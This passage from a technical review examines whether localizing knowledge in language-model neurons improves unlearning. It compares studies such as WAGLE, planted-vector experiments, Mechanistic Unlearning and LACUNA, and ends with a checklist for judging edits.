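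WAGLE is a close relative of the attribution methods. Its score begins with each weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which Lee and colleagues averaged over the entries of a value vector. With the activations $m_{i,t}$ and output gradients $g_t$ from the earlier formula for training value vectors, the sum over the entries of vector $v_i$ is

$$v_i \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t m_{i,t}\,(v_i \cdot g_t) = \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_{i,t}}$$

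WAGLE first scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of a loss. Basic LRP computes the same product in a simple ReLU network, but with a class score instead of a loss. WAGLE then applies a penalty for interfering with the retain set. Its poor results are therefore some evidence against choosing neurons by a single gradient, though integrated gradients or AttnLRP might do better.

All three methods may have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues made sure they knew which vectors held the information. They trained a model on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by training only those vectors and once by training a different random 10%.

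Knowing the true location made no detectable difference to unlearning. With NPO, the area under the curve in LLaMA3.1-8B was 0.619 for the true vectors and 0.625 for the others, and in OLMo2-7B the values were 0.639 and 0.638. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no p-value was below 0.3. In another test, the researchers trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce its outputs from before the forget set was added. Training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones.

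When the researchers trained the wrong vectors, the vectors where they had planted information about the authors didn't change. The model stopped giving the answers but still held the information, so resetting the wrong vectors to their earlier values would bring the answers back. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for concepts that models had learned in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the value vectors that encoded a concept, while ablating those vectors directly did remove the knowledge.

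### Finding the storage and choosing another place

Random selection also did well in a larger comparison. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of choosing value vectors on a dataset derived from TOFU, scoring each by forgetting minus damage to other behaviour. Random selection came third and WAGLE came last, both with NPO and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

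In a separate experiment, they trained synthetic facts into a model through either its own weights or a small set of added matrices called LoRA. Their locator identified which route had been used for a fact, scoring 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of 36 facts, so the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36.

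The figure of 17 follows almost automatically if half of the facts went in by each route, as the paper's 18 matched pairs suggest, and one route nearly always wins. The winning route then has to match the original one about half the time. The experiment shows that one place can be so much easier to train that the location of the information hardly matters, but not how much location matters among similar places, such as neurons in the same layer.

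Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by what an edit would do to them. For each group, they take one small step of the planned unlearning update, restricted to that group, and use gradients to predict the change $e$ in the loss on four sets of examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e_\text{forget} - \max(e_\text{retain},\, e_\text{protected},\, 0)}{|e_\text{neutral}| + \epsilon}$$

A group ranks highly if the step would raise the loss on unwanted text without raising it on text to be kept or changing neutral text much. The ranking depends on the training objective as well as the information to be removed. Equally large selections for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their vectors, which suggests that there is no single right set of neurons to edit.

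The practical gain is still small. The full method, which can also revise its selection during training, beat random vectors by 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, and those margins come from comparing results across different evaluation runs.

Large gradients alone are also a poor guide to where to edit. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports high gradients in the final layers of language models, but training only the last two layers led to poor unlearning.

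### Editing where the model looks a fact up

The best evidence for localization comes from a different way of choosing the location. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish components that look up a fact from components that turn the result into an answer. In the earlier Dublin example, the first neuron does the lookup and the second only passes the result on, so a method based only on the output can easily select the wrong neuron.

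They edited facts about athletes' sports and more general facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup layers for athletes, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For the general facts, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that contribute most through those components. They compared editing these layers with editing selections made by causal tracing and attribution patching, editing random selections of the same size, and training the whole model.

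Edits to the lookup layers held up better than other edits when the researchers turned the question into multiple choice. When the researchers retrained the models on half of the edited facts, the original answers to the other half also came back more slowly or not at all. If the edits had only blocked access to the answers, relearning some facts could have restored access to all of them. Probes showed that the models' internal activations reflected the new answers more than they did after other edits. Edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching were often no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

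For athletes, probes were used both to choose the layers and to help judge the edits, so the probe-based test may favour the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem. The method also selects whole feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show that anyone can pick out the individual neurons that hold a fact.

These results are a reason for caution with LRP and IG, which normally start from the model's answer, as attribution patching does. A researcher could instead start the backward pass from a probe's score for "basketball" at the athlete's name, though none of these studies tried this. Doing so would credit the neurons that supply the information and leave out those that later convert it into an answer.

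### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted information on a larger scale than Lee and colleagues or Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues had. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, excluding the embeddings, normalization layers and last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. When each group was assigned only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models could not memorize the details reliably.

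The data to forget came from three groups, and the data to keep came from three. The researchers tested three existing methods: SimNPO, which can change any weight, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first choose which parts of the model to change. They also tested their own method, which is given the true location of the data to forget. It changes only the weights there, raising the loss on that data and lowering it on the data to keep.

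Precision here is the chance that a random weight from the true location shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no precision. The table gives the results for removing email addresses. The middle columns show the percentage of each answer's tokens that the model still gets right, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model and method | Precision | Data to forget | Data to keep | Change in MMLU score (points) |
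|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B, true location | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B, true location | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

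The existing methods changed the right weights barely more than any others. In the larger model, SimNPO also severely damaged general knowledge. MemFlex appears to match the method given the true location in that model, but the answers the model should keep had an average probability of 0.0%, compared with 99.9% when the edit used the true location.

After further training on other people's details, the models edited at the true location revealed the fewest removed email addresses. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as editing at the true location did, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it also removed phone numbers more thoroughly.

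Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But they did not compare it with the same training restricted to an equally large random set of weights, so the success could come partly from the training objective or from changing fewer weights. Their method's high precision is not evidence for this conclusion either, because they gave the method the location.

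The low precision of the other methods also needs careful interpretation, because the masks scatter individual weights at random. About 15% of any neuron's weights belong to the forget set, so a method that selects whole neurons can't gain precision by selecting better ones. LACUNA tests whether unlearning changes the right individual weights, and a list of neurons from LRP or IG could fail that test even if it would be useful in an ordinary model.

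### Can the results be reconciled?

One possible explanation is that knowing the true location would help, but current estimates are too imprecise. IG, for example, found only 4–21% of the planted neurons in the main test by Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues. Another is that an edit can override information without removing it. Hase and colleagues suggest this may be why ROME works in layers where tracing finds little of a fact.

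Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score of "Dublin". Editing another layer to subtract 4 would stop the model from answering "Dublin", but the first layer would still add 3. If later training weakened the subtraction from 4 to 1, the score would rise to 2 and the answer could return. Reducing the first layer's contribution to zero instead would leave no suppressed contribution for later training to expose.

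| Experiment | Source of the location | Relearning or probe tests | Did the location help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Causal tracing | No | Hardly |
| Lee and colleagues, ranked vectors | Three localization methods | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, planted vectors | Known | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues, two routes | Known | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Lookup layers | Yes | Yes |
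| Boglioni and colleagues | Known | Yes | Apparently, but no random control |

Knowing the location helped only in the two studies that tested whether the information could return. This is expected if overriding the information is enough to change the output but leaves the information in place. Imprecise estimates can explain why Lee and colleagues found no advantage from the three localization methods, and may also contribute to the weak results for causal tracing.

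Neither imprecision nor overriding explains all the results. Several localization methods did worse than random selection, but imprecision should only make them about as good as random. Perhaps these methods favour neurons that are active on most text, and training those neurons does more damage. Imprecision also can't explain the planted experiment by Lee and colleagues, where the location was known exactly. Overriding explains why the wrong vectors worked in that experiment, but not why the right ones had no advantage. A relearning test on those models could determine whether the right vectors had an advantage that the output measures missed.

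The explanations also don't account for the other information in the weights. Lee and colleagues had trained all the weights on the retain set, so the true location also held information about the authors to keep. In LACUNA, separate weights held the information about the people to forget and the people to keep, so an edit to one set couldn't directly damage the other. This might be why editing the true location improved even the ordinary output scores there.

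*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this idea. It varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. Models that shared less structure between the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep had better trade-offs with all three unlearning methods. In an ordinary model, information about different people probably overlaps, so even a perfect map might help less than LACUNA suggests.

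Planted information is also learned later than most real knowledge. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that recently learned information is the hardest to unlearn, and that the damage done by the same unlearning method can vary greatly with when the model learned the forget set.

### Locations that shift during training

A correct list of components can also go out of date while an edit is under way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as they trained them on various tasks. At each stage, they measured how much the output depended on each connection between the model's weight matrices, then added up the changes since the start:

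$$D = \sum_e \left| I_\text{before}(e) - I_\text{after}(e) \right|$$

Here $I(e)$ is the effect on the output of replacing the signal along connection $e$ with the signal from another input. The set of important connections changed substantially, even on tasks the model had already mastered. Connections in attention layers changed much more than those in feed-forward layers.

Training that changes only the components that mattered at the start may freeze the ones that would have become important. Chen and colleagues argue that localized edits have seemed successful mainly because researchers tried them on factual knowledge, which depends more on the stable feed-forward layers. However, their measure, $D$, would rise if every connection's effect grew in the same proportion, even though the most important connections were still the same. They also report that the model replaced many of its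 critical components on one task, which proportional growth can't explain.

For value vectors, the shift may not matter much. Qian and colleagues paused unlearning after 160 of 200 steps and tried replacing up to 10% of the selected vectors. On the TOFU-based data, the best replacement would have improved the score by an average of only 0.006 with NPO and 0.013 with SimNPO, while scores differed by as much as 0.3 between selection methods. Larger or earlier replacements might have helped more. Someone editing a skill that depends on attention has more reason to recompute the list during training.

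### A checklist for judging an edit

These checks apply whether the list of neurons came from LRP, IG or another method:

1. Ask for the information in other ways. Use paraphrases, reversed questions and multiple choice for a fact, and new images for a class. None of these examples should have helped to choose the neurons.
2. Measure what the network should have kept, starting with the classes or facts most like the removed one. Check how confident the network is as well as whether it is right, and compare methods at the same level of retained ability.
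3. Train probes on several hidden layers, and compare their accuracy with that of probes on a network that never learned the information.
4. Retrain the edited network on part of the removed information and test it on the rest. If the rest returns faster than a network without that information could learn it, the edit has probably hidden it.
5. Repeat the edit on random neurons, using the same number of neurons and the same training. Tune both versions equally and average several random draws. If the random neurons do as well on all the other checks, the scores didn't improve the edit.
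6. Repeat it again with a layer-matched control. If only this control does as well as the original edit, the scores helped to choose layers but not neurons.
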